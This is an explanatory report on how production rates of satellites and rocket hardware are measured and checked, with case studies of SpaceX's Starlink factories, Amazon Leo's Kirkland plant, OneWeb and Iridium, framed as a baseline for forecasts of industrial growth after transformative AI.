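# Production rates of rocket engines and satellites as a baseline for industrial scaling

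## What a production rate measures and how it is checked

A production rate is the number of finished units that leave a factory in a week, month or year. For most of the space age, manufacturers built satellites to order, singly or in short series, so few people outside the industry needed the term for them. That changed with constellations, groups of satellites that provide one service together. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), a public tally by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026. Nearly two thirds of them, 11,177, belonged to Starlink, the broadband constellation of the American company SpaceX. Building satellites in such numbers requires series production, as does building much of the rocket hardware that launches them.

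### The hardware

A rocket that reaches orbit has at least two stages, which fire one after the other. The first stage, or booster, supplies the thrust at liftoff and then separates. The upper stage carries the cargo the rest of the way. Each stage has one or more engines, which burn propellant and expel the hot gas. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has nine Merlin engines on the booster and one Merlin, adapted to vacuum, on the upper stage, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to offer shares to the public. The booster normally lands, and SpaceX refurbishes it and flies it again. The upper stage falls back into the atmosphere, so an ordinary Falcon 9 flight uses up one upper stage and one of its ten engines.

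A satellite has two main parts. The bus is the body that supplies power, steering and propulsion. The payload is the equipment that does the satellite's job, such as antennas or a camera. (The word is a nuisance here, since to a rocket builder the whole satellite is payload.)

### One factory, three true numbers

Suppose a company opens a plant designed to build 20 communications satellites a week, or 1,040 a year. That is its nameplate capacity, the output a company designs a factory to reach, or announces for it, whether or not the factory has ever reached it. The plant ships its first satellite in January and has shipped 260 by the end of December, an average of five a week. In its best four weeks, late in the year, it finishes 48, or 12 a week. Scaled up to a full year, that gives a run rate of 624.

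The owner can now truthfully describe the line as a 1,040-a-year factory, as a factory running at 624 a year, or as a factory that built 260 satellites last year. Comparing this plant's 1,040 with a competitor's 260 means comparing a plan with a result, and the two factories may well be identical.

Takt time is the interval between finished units that a line must keep to meet its target. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Takt Time* defines it as available production time divided by customer demand, so a factory that works 480 minutes a day and needs to supply 240 widgets must finish one every two minutes. The term comes from German aircraft plants of the 1930s, where it meant the interval at which aircraft moved to the next work station. The invented satellite plant works 80 hours a week and plans to finish 20 satellites in that time, so its takt time is four hours. In its best month the actual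 interval was six hours and 40 minutes. Building each satellite can take much longer than either interval, because the plant works on many at once. If each one spent three weeks on the line, 60 would be there at the same time when the plant ran at its planned rate.

The ramp is the period in which a new line climbs from its first units to that planned rate, and this plant is still in it after twelve months. Further increases may depend on lead time, the delay between ordering a part, machine or factory and having it in use. If the line needs a second vacuum test chamber to exceed 12 a week, and the chamber takes 14 months to arrive, hiring more people will not help much in the meantime.

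Finally, a production rate counts units, but the size and design of a unit can change. SpaceX alone distinguishes V1, V2 Mini and V3 broadband satellites. If the invented plant switches to a model three times as heavy and its output drops from 12 satellites a week to eight, its production rate falls by a third while the total mass it produces each week doubles.

### Doubling time

Growth is easiest to compare as a doubling time, the time in which a rate or a stock becomes twice as large at its present growth. If a factory's rate is R1 at one date and R2 after an interval Δt, the doubling time is

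T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(R2/R1)

The formula above assumes steady exponential growth, R2 = R1 × 2^(Δt/T), and follows from taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T. If a plant's annual output rises from 200 satellites to 500 over three years, the ratio is 2.5. Its natural logarithm is 0.916, and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time T is 3 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 2.3 years.

The calculation uses two points and ignores whatever happened between them. Perhaps the plant made 200 satellites a year until a second line opened, jumped to 500 in the last year of the window, and has stayed there since. Measuring only the year of the jump gives a doubling time of nine months, which projects to about 7,800 satellites a year three years later, when the plant is still making 500. The years after the jump give no doubling time at all, because R2 equals R1 and the logarithm is zero. The 2.3 years from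 the full window looks more sensible, but it describes a smooth climb that never took place. The only real remedy is more data points, preferably over a span much longer than one ramp.

Mixing different kinds of production figures causes a similar error. If someone uses the satellite plant's 260 finished units for this year and its nameplate capacity of 1,040 for next year, production appears to quadruple in a year, which implies a doubling time of six months even if actual output has not changed.

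A stock, such as the total number of satellites built, can grow while the production rate stays constant. If a plant makes 500 satellites every year, its total goes from 500 to 1,000 in one year, to 2,000 after two more and to 4,000 after another four. A chart of satellites in orbit can therefore rise steeply for years without any increase in annual production.

### Making more satellites and making more factories

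A satellite plant's output can rise because the production line finishes ramping up, because the owner adds a night shift, or because a second building opens. The first two can raise output only so far, and the third depends on other industries: construction firms, toolmakers, and suppliers of test equipment and chips. In June 2026, for example, SpaceX expected to more than double the size of its plant in Bastrop, Texas, within the year, partly to make solar cells and computing satellites there. That expansion would increase the capacity to make space hardware, but it would be little evidence of how fast anyone can increase the supply of builders and machine tools.

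If equipment makers can fit out only two satellite plants a year, the number of plants grows linearly and its doubling time keeps getting longer. Output grows exponentially over the long run only if the capacity to build plants grows in proportion to what already exists. A small industry's growth can look exponential for quite a while without meeting this condition, because the industry draws workers and machines from a much larger economy that is barely affected.

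People who forecast the economy after transformative AI look at these rates because they need a starting level of output and a growth rate. Transformative AI means AI that can do most human cognitive work and so change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and physical output accelerates rapidly. Space hardware is a tempting test case because it combines electronics, precision machining and heavy testing, and because launches are public. Some plans for it are also very large. SpaceX has a long-term goal of putting 100 gigawatts of computing satellites into orbit each year, which is about a million metric tons of cargo at its planned 100 kilowatts per ton. Small differences in the assumed growth rate matter a great deal at that scale. The hypothetical factory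 above gave doubling times of both 2.3 years and nine months. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is about 23 years at the slower rate and less than eight at the faster one.

### Grades of evidence

Outsiders rarely see a factory's monthly totals, so they rely on evidence that varies widely in quality. A reasonable ranking, from best to worst, is company filings that carry legal liability, counts of objects launched, serial numbers seen by observers, remarks by officials, and production targets. The ranking is based on how directly each kind of evidence relates to factory output and how trustworthy it is.

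SpaceX's registration statement gives an average of approximately 70 satellites a week at the Starlink factory in Redmond, Washington, from December 2025 to April 2026, and converts this to 3,640 a year. The weekly average is a measurement, but the annual figure is a run rate extrapolated from five months of production, or roughly 1,500 satellites.

Readers have reason to trust a production rate in a registration statement because a false one can be expensive for those responsible. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can sue the directors, everyone who signed it, the underwriters who sold the shares, and the accountants or engineers who vouched for parts of it. Most of these people can avoid liability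 by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what it said. The company that issued the shares cannot use that defence.

This still falls short of a factory audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the cover page of SpaceX's carries the standard notice saying so. SEC staff do read these documents closely. In *Post-mortem*, McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026) counted 56 comments in the staff's first letter to SpaceX, against an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. The comments they matched to changes in the text mainly concerned user counts, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment, and tax, rather than production rates.

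A company also chooses the period it reports. In SpaceX's confidential draft of March 2026, the same average of 70 satellites a week covered only December to February. The later version added two months and kept the average, which suggests that output was roughly level through the spring, although the word "approximately" leaves room for a difference of a few satellites a week.

Launch counts rank second, below filings, only because they measure launches rather than production. They are probably more reliable than any count a company publishes, since independent observers can track objects in orbit and a manufacturer cannot easily report a satellite that does not exist.

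When a maker publishes no production figures, observers can estimate them from serial numbers. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated Germany's monthly tank production from the numbers stamped on captured tanks and their parts. If a maker numbers its units in order from 1, and an observer sees a random sample of k units of which the highest number is m, a good estimate of the total built is m + m/k − 1. Someone who photographs five engines numbered 14, 52, 71, 103 and 120 would estimate 120 + 24 − 1, or 143. Repeating the estimate six months later gives a production rate. These assumptions may not hold for rocket engines. Engines on view at a launch site tend to be recent, so the sample is not random. A maker may also skip numbers or restart them with a new version, and some numbers may belong to engines that failed on the test stand.

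Remarks by officials are less precise. GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond* reported that Rajeev Badyal, an Amazon vice president, told an audience in the spring of 2026 that the company's satellite venture could now produce "tens of satellites a week". "Tens" might mean 20 or 90, and "could" refers to capacity rather than output. In August, GeekWire's *Elon Musk says Starlink could deliver most of the world's internet* reported a more precise number from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said the company had close to 400 satellites in orbit. Building 400 satellites at 20 a week would take 20 weeks. The two statements are compatible, because the production rate may have been new or satellites may have been waiting for rockets, but outsiders can check only Jassy's.

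Targets rank last as evidence of a production rate, wherever they appear. The U.S. Code protects many forward-looking statements by companies from lawsuits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering, so SpaceX had a reason to word its 100-gigawatt goal carefully. Even so, a goal is not a report of output, and a company that sincerely holds one and misses it has not reported its output falsely.

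### Why launches bound production only loosely

For hardware that flies once, the number of units built in a year equals the number launched, plus any increase in the number in storage, plus those that the maker scrapped or kept on the ground. Of the invented plant's 260 satellites, say 180 flew, ten failed their tests and 70 went into storage. An outsider who counts launches underestimates that year's production by almost a third. The next year the plant builds 600 satellites and launches 650, some of them from storage, so the same method overestimates production. Only the total launched since the plant opened gives a firm lower limit on production, because a company cannot have launched more satellites than it has built.

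The number of satellites launched is a better guide to production than the number in orbit, which leaves out satellites that were built but have since been lost or retired. Spaceweather.com's chart *Starlinks Launched* (2026), drawn from McDowell's data, shows that 11,513 Starlink satellites had been launched by 13 March 2026. Scientific American reported that 10,020 were in orbit four days later. Some of the other 1,500 or so had come down at the end of their service. Jonathan's Space Pages also has separate categories for satellites whose rocket failed to reach orbit and for those that malfunctioned before reaching their working altitude. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* reports that Starlink added 900 satellites in the third quarter of 2026. That figure is a change in the number in orbit, so it needs the same caution as a measure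 of production.

When rocket parts are reused, the number of launches doesn't indicate how many parts were built. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025 with nine booster engines per flight, but multiplying the two to get 1,485 doesn't show how many of those engines SpaceX built that year. By the end of March 2026, more than 540 of the rocket's roughly 620 launches had used a booster that had flown before. Upper stages are not reused, so the 165 flights in 2025 consumed 165 of them. The launch record shows that SpaceX built those stages, but not when it built each one or how many more it had in storage.

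## How Starlink satellites are built and how output has grown since 2019

SpaceX builds its Starlink satellites in Redmond, a suburb of Seattle. In 2025 it added a 270,000-square-foot campus in nearby Woodinville, bringing its floor space in Washington state to more than 700,000 square feet, according to Starlink's annual report, *Progress 2025*. No other factory has built as many satellites that reached orbit, and SpaceX or its analysts have given figures for the factory's output several times since 2020.

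### The Redmond line

SpaceX gave the satellite a flat body to suit the rocket, so that satellites could be stacked for launch. According to eoPortal, a reference site on space missions, the first generation needed no dispenser, the frame that usually holds satellites apart and releases them. Sixty of these satellites fitted on a Falcon 9.

In 2018 Rajeev Badyal, who then ran SpaceX's satellite programme, wanted three more rounds of test satellites before going ahead, according to a source in The Christian Science Monitor's *Under pressure from Musk, SpaceX hustles to launch satellites*. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, thought cheaper, simpler satellites would do. Musk prevailed, and the first 60 flew in May 2019 without the laser links that SpaceX planned for later models, SpaceNews reported.

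SpaceX makes most of the large assemblies itself. Its registration statement lists bus structures, phased-array antennas, propulsion, solar arrays and lasers among the work done at Redmond. During 2025 the company also took over more of the machining and circuit-board assembly, which Starlink says improved yields and made the satellites cheaper.

Starlink's *Progress 2024* (2024) describes the components of the current model, the V2 Mini. Five phased-array antennas serve customers. Each consists of many small antennas that together steer a beam without moving parts. Three more antennas connect the satellite to ground stations, and three lasers exchange data with other satellites at up to 200 gigabits per second. The thruster ionises argon gas and accelerates it electrically. Two solar arrays and a battery supply power, four reaction wheels turn the satellite, and cameras determine its orientation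 from the stars.

To build 70 satellites a week, the plant needs 350 phased arrays, 280 reaction wheels and 210 lasers. The laser shop, which has its own production staff according to SpaceX's job notice *Laser Production Technician (Starlink)*, would have to finish a laser every 48 minutes, day and night. Final assembly, if it also runs around the clock, would have to complete a satellite every two hours and 24 minutes. Longer shifts or more staff in final assembly would not raise output in a week when one of the component shops falls behind.

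Satellite makers normally shake satellites and run them in a vacuum before shipping them. SpaceX also tests new satellites in orbit, a check that few builders of large satellites can risk. It releases them below 400 kilometres, where those that fail their first tests soon come down, either under their own power or through air drag. In early 2023, after nearly 4,000 satellites, Starlink put reliability at around 99%. Because an occasional faulty unit means losing only one satellite from a batch, SpaceX has less reason to slow production to find every defect. After assembly, staff pack the satellites for transport to the launch sites in Florida and California.

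### From 120 a month to 70 a week

Jonathan Hofeller, a Starlink vice president, told a conference in March 2020 that the factory was building six satellites a day, as *SpaceX Starlink factory building satellites four times faster than closest competitor* (2020) reported. Tesmanian quoted a slide from SpaceX's July presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator: "now building 120 satellites per month". The two figures agree if the factory worked about 20 days a month.

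Launch totals give some idea of production in the years that followed. SpaceX had launched nearly 600 satellites by August 2020, according to Assembly Magazine's *SpaceX is Manufacturing 100-Plus Internet Satellites per Month* (2020), and nearly 4,000 by early 2023. That is about 3,400 satellites in 30 months, or 113 a month. Unless SpaceX was stockpiling satellites, the factory was making hardly more of them at the start of 2023 than in the summer of 2020.

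Output then rose. The research firm Quilty Space estimates that SpaceX built 2,880 satellites in 2024 and was building about 340 a month by April 2026 (Forrester 2026, in *Analyst*). SpaceX gave a rate of 70 a week in an August 2025 factory video, summarised by PCMag. The most recent measured figure is still the registration statement's average of about 70 a week.

| Period | Figure given | Satellites per week | Origin |
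|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 6 a day | 30, at five days a week | SpaceX executive |
| July 2020 | 120 a month | 28 | SpaceX slides for the FCC |
| 2024 | 2,880 in the year | 55 | Quilty estimate |
| August 2025 | 70 a week | 70 | SpaceX video |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | about 70 a week on average | 70 | SpaceX registration statement |
| April 2026 | about 340 a month | 78 | Quilty estimate |

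Quilty's latest rate comes to more than 4,000 satellites a year, compared with 3,640 in SpaceX's registration statement for nearly the same months. Quilty published its estimate before the registration statement was public, and may have based it on a month of high output or estimated capacity rather than output. The factory did have months of high output, since Starlink reported that it "achieved and exceeded" 70 satellites a week in 2025. But SpaceX's figure is the better baseline because it averages five months, including holidays, and the company is legally liable for it.

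Both figures are run rates. In 2025 SpaceX launched more than 3,000 Starlink satellites on more than 120 Falcon 9 flights. Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2025) lists the batches on the nine Starlink flights of August 2025, which carried 236 satellites, or about 26 each. At that average, 120 flights carry about 3,100 satellites, 15% less than the 3,640 that a factory making 70 a week would build in a year. But the factory probably did not run at that rate all year. If output rose evenly from 55 a week in January to 70 in early August and then held steady, the year's total would be about 3,400. About 300 satellites, or four weeks' output, would then be in packing, transit or storage, which seems reasonable for a company with launch sites on two coasts.

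Quilty's estimate of 2,880 satellites for 2024 is harder to reconcile with the launch record. SpaceX launched 1,982 Starlink satellites that year and 84 of Starshield, its government version, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2024). If it built 2,880, the number in storage grew by about 800 over the year, which is possible but expensive. Quilty may instead have taken a monthly rate of 240 from late in the year and multiplied it by 12. In that case, actual output in 2024 would have been lower and would have grown faster into 2025.

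### Doubling times in units, mass and capacity

Starlink production grew from 120 satellites a month in July 2020 to 70 a week in August 2025, a factor of 2.5 in just over five years. The doubling time over that period is 3.8 years. The rate then stayed level up to April 2026, and including those months lengthens the doubling time to 4.3 years.

Both figures average over growth that came in steps. If the factory still made about 120 satellites a month in February 2023, nearly all of the growth happened over the next two and a half years, with a doubling time of about 1.9 years. Extrapolating that rate would put output in April 2026 roughly 30% above its August 2025 level, but it was about the same.

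A satellite from 2025 is also much heavier than one from 2020. A V1 weighed 260 kilograms. SpaceNews cited a Quilty estimate of 730 kilograms for the V2 Mini, while de Selding wrote in *Starlink* that the newest version weighs 575 kilograms less than its predecessor. According to Starlink's 2024 report, however, about 575 kilograms is the total launch mass of the "Optimized" V2 Mini. That is nearly 22% less than the original V2 Mini, which must therefore have weighed about 737 kilograms.

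The batch sizes confirm that 575 kilograms is the mass of the lighter V2 Mini, not the amount removed from the original. A Falcon 9 carried 60 V1s (15.6 metric tons), 23 original V2 Minis (17.0 tons), or up to 29 of the lighter ones (16.7 tons). If removing 575 kilograms had made the satellite 22% lighter, the original would have weighed 2.6 tons, and 23 of them would have been far too heavy for the rocket.

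Data capacity has grown even more than mass. Starlink gives 96 Gbps for a V2 Mini and 24 Gbps for the V1.5, a later version of the first generation. The table below uses 24 for the satellites of 2020 as well, which if anything understates the growth. (A terabit per second, or Tbps, is 1,000 Gbps.)

| Annual output at the stated rate | July 2020 | August 2025 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
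| Satellites | 1,440 | 3,640 | 2.5 times | 3.8 years |
| Mass | 374 metric tons | 2,093 metric tons | 5.6 times | 2.0 years |
| Data capacity | 35 Tbps | 349 Tbps | 10 times | 1.5 years |

Which of the three measures matters most depends on the question. For an internet provider it is capacity, but much of the gain in capacity comes from better antennas and chips, and adding a production line does not produce further design improvements. Mass is more useful for forecasting industrial growth because it tracks materials and launch needs, though a kilogram of laser is much harder to make than a kilogram of aluminium panel.

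Recent growth also looks different when measured by mass. Quilty's figure of 2,880 satellites for 2024, multiplied by the original V2 Mini's weight, comes to about 2,120 metric tons. The factory now makes 70 of the lighter model a week, or about 2,090 metric tons a year. The number of satellites therefore rose by 26%, but their total mass did not rise. SpaceX may have switched to the lighter model before the end of 2024, in which case total mass grew a little.

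Cost would be a fourth measure, but the estimates conflict. Quilty put a V1 at about $200,000 and a V2 Mini at $800,000. Since the V2 Mini has four times the capacity, the cost per Gbps would not have changed. Yet TMF Associates, a consultancy, reads the registration statement as showing a threefold reduction in cost per Gbps. The capacity figures also seem inconsistent. Starlink seems to put the capacity it added in 2024 at more than 300 Tbps, but 1,982 satellites at 96 Gbps supply only 190 Tbps. The larger figure may include capacity added since the V2 Mini's introduction in 2023.

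### Why the rate levelled off

SpaceX gave the same production rate in August 2025 as it did for the following winter and spring, possibly because it had no rockets to launch more satellites. In March 2020, Musk was already saying that the company built satellites faster than it could launch them. As the satellites grew heavier, the number on each Falcon 9 fell from 60 to 22, according to Communications Daily's *Quilty* (2025), and SpaceX had to fly more often to launch the same number of satellites.

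The launch record for 2025 partly supports this explanation. SpaceX launched its 1,900th Starlink satellite of the year on 31 August, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Launches 1,900th Starlink Satellite to Orbit in 2025* (2025), an average of 55 a week over eight months. In August it launched 53 a week, while the factory was making 70. From September to December it launched between 1,100 and 1,200 more, or 63 to 69 a week, which nearly matched the factory's output.

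From then on, any increase in output would have needed more flights. Launching 3,640 satellites a year takes 125 Falcon 9 flights carrying 29 each, and SpaceX flew little more than 120 for Starlink in 2025, so the factory's rate matched what the rocket could carry. This doesn't prove that flights limited production, because once SpaceX had used up its stored satellites, production could equally have limited flights.

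SpaceX had a second reason to stop expanding the line. It was about to replace the V2 Mini, so tooling to build more of them would have had a short useful life. The next model, V3, is too large for Falcon 9 and flies on Starship, SpaceX's much bigger rocket. Starlink says each V3 can deliver more than 1,000 Gbps to customers, over ten times the capacity of a V2 Mini. A shortage of space probably wasn't the obstacle, because the company added floor space at Woodinville and said its two sites had ample room for the production it expected in 2026.

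V3 production had begun by July 2026, when Starship carried 20 of the satellites on its 13th test flight (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). Those satellites did not enter orbit. Deployment began on 28 September 2026, when Starship reached orbit for the first time (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). It released 26 V3s, which still had to pass checks before they could add capacity (CircleID, *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*). SpaceX had therefore built at least 46 V3s by the end of September, but two test flights give little indication of its production rate.

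The switch to V3 satellites will make unit counts harder to interpret. In 2024 Quilty projected that a V3 would weigh 1,500 kilograms. If Redmond built only V3s and kept its output by mass at 2,090 metric tons a year, it would make about 27 satellites a week. The number of satellites built each year would fall by 60%, but their total capacity would quadruple.

Weak demand is the least convincing explanation. GeekWire reported that Starlink had 4.6 million customers at the end of 2024, more than 9 million a year later, and 10.3 million by the time of the registration statement. Demand dropped for one product, the "direct to cell" satellites that connect to ordinary phones. SpaceX finished the first set in mid-2025, after launching about 300 of them in six months, and their successors are waiting for Starship. But broadband satellites took their place on Falcon 9, and total launches rose.

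SpaceX probably built as many V2 Minis as Falcon 9 could lift and saved its expansion for V3. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about how fast a satellite factory can grow when launches are plentiful.

### How much of the output is replacement

Satellites in low orbits wear out, run short of propellant or become obsolete, and SpaceX then brings them down. If a factory makes a constant number each year and each works for a fixed time, the fleet eventually stops growing, at a size equal to

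fleet = annual production × working life

At a production rate of 3,640 satellites a year, the fleet would level off at 10,920 satellites if each lasts three years, 14,560 if each lasts four, and 18,200 if each lasts five. This assumes that every satellite reaches orbit and works, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

Starlink's 11,177 active satellites in November 2026 already exceed the first of these numbers, so if satellites lasted only three years, Redmond's whole output could not maintain the present fleet. The record so far suggests they last longer. SpaceX had launched nearly 4,000 satellites by early 2023, and by March 2026 only about 1,500 of all the satellites it had ever launched were no longer in orbit. Even if all 1,500 came from the early group, more than 60% of that group stayed in orbit for over three years, though some may have stopped working.

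If satellites last five years, keeping the present fleet the same size takes about 2,240 new satellites a year, or 43 a week, which is 61% of the factory's output. If they last four years, it takes 54 a week, or 77% of output.

SpaceX does not have to replace that many yet, because most of the fleet is young. With a five-year life, the 1,982 satellites from 2024 will need replacing in 2029 and the roughly 3,100 from 2025 in 2030. But retirements already affect the fleet's growth. Between 17 March and 26 November 2026, Starlink went from 10,020 satellites in orbit to 11,177 active ones, an increase of about 32 a week. The true increase was somewhat larger, because the second count leaves out dead satellites. A factory making 70 a week would have built about 2,500 in that time. Retirements probably account for much of the difference, and satellites in storage for some of the rest.

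A larger fleet needs a permanently higher production rate because its satellites must be replaced regularly. SpaceX has sought permission for close to 30,000 satellites. If each lasts five years, maintaining that fleet would require building 115 a week. TMF Associates estimated the cost of a fleet of 100,000 V3 satellites at about $2 million each, excluding launch. With the same lifespan, that fleet would require 385 a week, five and a half times the present rate, and each V3 is more than twice as heavy as the satellites built now.

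### User terminals at Bastrop

SpaceX makes far more customer terminals than satellites. A Starlink kit contains a flat phased-array antenna and a router. In 2021 the company made 5,000 terminals a week, according to Wccftech's *Starlink Is Manufacturing 5,000 Dishes Per Week Outlines Executive* (2021). It then opened a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that takes in plastic pellets and raw aluminium and ships finished kits. *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day (video)* describes how that plant went from nothing to more than 70,000 kits a week in less than two years.

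By the end of 2025, SpaceX could make more than 170,000 Starlink kits a week across the United States, or about 2,400 for every satellite. Kit production capacity had doubled about every ten months on average since 2021, compared with every 3.8 years for satellites. Kits are closer to consumer electronics. They are made with injection moulding and die-casting machines that other industries already buy in quantity, and they don't need to be launched.

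This comparison mixes output with capacity, though, because the 5,000 was a production rate and Starlink described the 170,000 as "production capabilities". The year before, the company had put its capacity at 110,000 kits a week, or 5.5 million a year. It produced and sold 3.9 million in 2024.

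## Satellite production lines at Amazon, OneWeb and smaller makers

Motorola built satellites on an assembly line before SpaceX did, in the 1990s, for Iridium, a constellation of 66 satellites that connects handheld phones anywhere on Earth. The line worked well but then ran out of orders, and OneWeb's later line in Florida had a similar problem. Amazon's line has plenty of orders, but the company has too few rockets to launch the satellites.

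### Iridium

Motorola built its Iridium satellites on a moving line, whereas a satellite normally stays in one place while technicians come to it to add parts. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Iridium*, the company's Bary Bertiger said that building a satellite took 4.3 days, compared with several months by the usual method. Space Daily's *Iridium Rollout Continues Without a Hitch* gave a figure of just under 25 days in 1997. Both figures make sense if a satellite was finished every 4.3 days and each one spent 25 days on the line. Motorola would then have had about six satellites on the line at once and finished seven a month. This rate is consistent with the launch of 72 Iridium satellites between May 1997 and May 1998, about one every five days.

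Motorola took its methods from factories that made cars, appliances and mobile phones. *Manufacturing Technologies, the Key to a 66 Small Satellite System* contrasts these methods with the older practice of making each component cheap and reliable on its own, which works only for runs of fewer than three satellites. In a longer run, a more expensive part that is quicker to install or test can be worth buying because it saves time on every satellite. Motorola also tracked build times and defects continuously.

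Commercial service began in November 1998, and Iridium went bankrupt nine months later. By March 2000 its phones were about to stop working, as MacCormack and Herman recount in *The Rise and Fall of Iridium*. New owners rescued the network, but its satellites were nearly new and needed no replacements for years. Bertiger had expected the line's methods to become standard for most of Motorola's future satellites, but no other constellation followed to keep the line in use. The likeliest candidate was Teledesic, a far larger broadband network. A Boeing executive quoted in Aviation Week's *Satellite Production Line* thought four satellites a week possible for it, but Teledesic never reached series production.

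When Iridium replaced its fleet, other companies built the satellites more slowly than Motorola had built the originals. Orbital Sciences began assembling 81 of the new satellites in March 2014 and planned to take three years, according to SatNews' *Orbital Sciences'… NEXT Huge Project…81 Satellites For Iridium!* (2014). Thales' *Iridium NEXT* describes a push to raise deliveries to as many as five a month, compared with the seven Motorola had reached. The old satellites still worked, so Iridium had little reason to pay for a faster line.

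### OneWeb

In 2019 Airbus and OneWeb, a British broadband company, opened a factory in Florida for satellites of about 150 kilograms. Workers assemble components into standard modules, and automated vehicles carry the modules to stations where teams join them. SpaceNews reported that a satellite takes two weeks to go through the plant, which finishes up to two a day. Each satellite then spends two days in one of 32 test chambers. If each chamber holds one satellite, the chambers could test 16 a day, so they did not limit production.

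OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, with 74 satellites in orbit, after its main investor stopped funding it. The British government and the Indian company Bharti bought it, and launches resumed that December. In 2022 OneWeb lost access to the Russian rockets it had been using, but by March 2023 it had still launched 618 satellites, enough for global coverage. The Florida factory built all but the first six, an average of about 14 a month since it opened. That is around a third of its best rate of two a day, or about 40 a month. The interruptions came from OneWeb's finances and its launch supplier rather than from the factory.

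After that the constellation needed few new satellites. Airbus sold versions of the same bus to other customers, including 42 to Northrop Grumman for a military network. Eutelsat, the French operator that has owned OneWeb since 2023, has ordered 440 replacements, which Airbus is building on a different line in Toulouse. The first 32 were due to launch on 30 November 2026, according to a notice carried alongside SatNews' *Amazon Leo Scheduled to Launch 40 Satellites on ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2026). Iridium's second generation was also built on a different line, but by a different manufacturer.

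### Amazon's ramp at Kirkland

Amazon Leo, a broadband constellation called Project Kuiper until November 2025, needs 3,232 satellites for its first generation. Amazon took over an empty building in Kirkland, near Seattle, in December 2022 and converted it into a satellite plant within 15 months. Manufacturing Dive reported a planned capacity of four satellites a day, which Amazon later raised to five.

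In May 2024 Advanced Television (2024) described the plant as "in full production" and expected it to make five satellites a day. But two years later Rajeev Badyal, who runs Amazon Leo, said the company had been working around the clock to make one satellite a month "just a little over a year ago", GeekWire reported. Part of the delay came from Amazon's decision to re-engineer the satellite after its prototypes had worked in orbit, which set back mass production by nine months, according to New Space Economy's account of an Amazon filing to the FCC.

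If Badyal's figure of one satellite a month was ever accurate, it was not for long. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* that the first 27 satellites took six months, or more than four a month. Those 27 flew in late April 2025, and Amazon had launched 102 by 11 August.

Counting launched and stored satellites together gives a better record of how production grew. By mid-March 2026 Amazon had launched 212 satellites. Amazon said at the time that it had over 200 more stacked for launch in Florida and was preparing another load in French Guiana. The total was about 440 if the French Guiana load was the usual 32. By early October the total had reached 1,000.

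| Period | Satellites per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First six months of production | 1 | 27 built |
| Late April 2025 to mid-March 2026 | about 9 | launched or ready to launch |
| Mid-March to early October 2026 | about 19 | rise in the total to 1,000 |
| October 2026 | 27 | rate reported by Stanciuc |
| March 2026 | 30 | stated capacity |

The second and third rows are approximate, because any finished satellites that Amazon was storing elsewhere in March would raise the second row's average and lower the third's. Even so, the plant clearly went from one satellite a week to around 20 in less than two years. This is the best-documented recent production increase outside SpaceX. At the 600 to 700 kilograms per satellite estimated in SmallSat News (2026), 27 satellites a week come to about 910 metric tons a year, or around 44% of Starlink's output by mass.

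Amazon makes its own propulsion systems, and some of its design engineers work in the factory, where they can fix problems as they arise. According to Stanciuc, it also used methods from consumer electronics to cut checks from weeks to hours. Testing time matters more as a line speeds up. A plant finishing 27 satellites a week would need 54 test chambers if each satellite spent two weeks in one, but only two if the test took eight hours.

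### Rockets and the regulator

Amazon deliberately slowed the Kirkland line, saying in March 2026 that it had adjusted its weekly targets to match the availability of rockets. In May GeekWire reported that hundreds of finished satellites were in storage in Florida. By October Amazon had built 1,000 satellites and had 396 in orbit. The difference of about 600 equals 22 weeks' output at the rate Amazon was then reporting.

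Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on its pad in May, and a nozzle fault grounded United Launch Alliance's (ULA) Vulcan. Vulcan, which was supposed to carry nearly half the constellation, then failed on 15 November with 40 Amazon Leo satellites aboard (Canales, 2026, *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation by 2029*). Nine days later, an Ariane 6 launched 36 satellites (Rojas, 2026, *Arianespace launches 36 Amazon satellites after Vulcan failure*). That took the total in orbit past 400 (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*); adding 36 to October's 396 gives 432.

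Amazon's licence requires it to launch all 3,232 satellites by mid-2029. It has about 2,800 left to launch in 140 weeks, or 20 a week, and has averaged just over five a week since April 2025. Production is much further ahead than launches. Amazon (2026) said on 2 December that it had built more than a third of the first generation, which means at least 1,078 satellites. Building the rest and replacing the 40 lost ones by the deadline would take about 16 a week, and the plant seems able to make well over that. At 27 a week, Amazon would finish by the middle of 2028.

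The same announcement gives reason to doubt that 27 a week is a settled rate. Reaching a total of 1,078 by early December required only 78 new satellites since early October, about ten a week. Amazon may well have built many more, but it gave no exact count.

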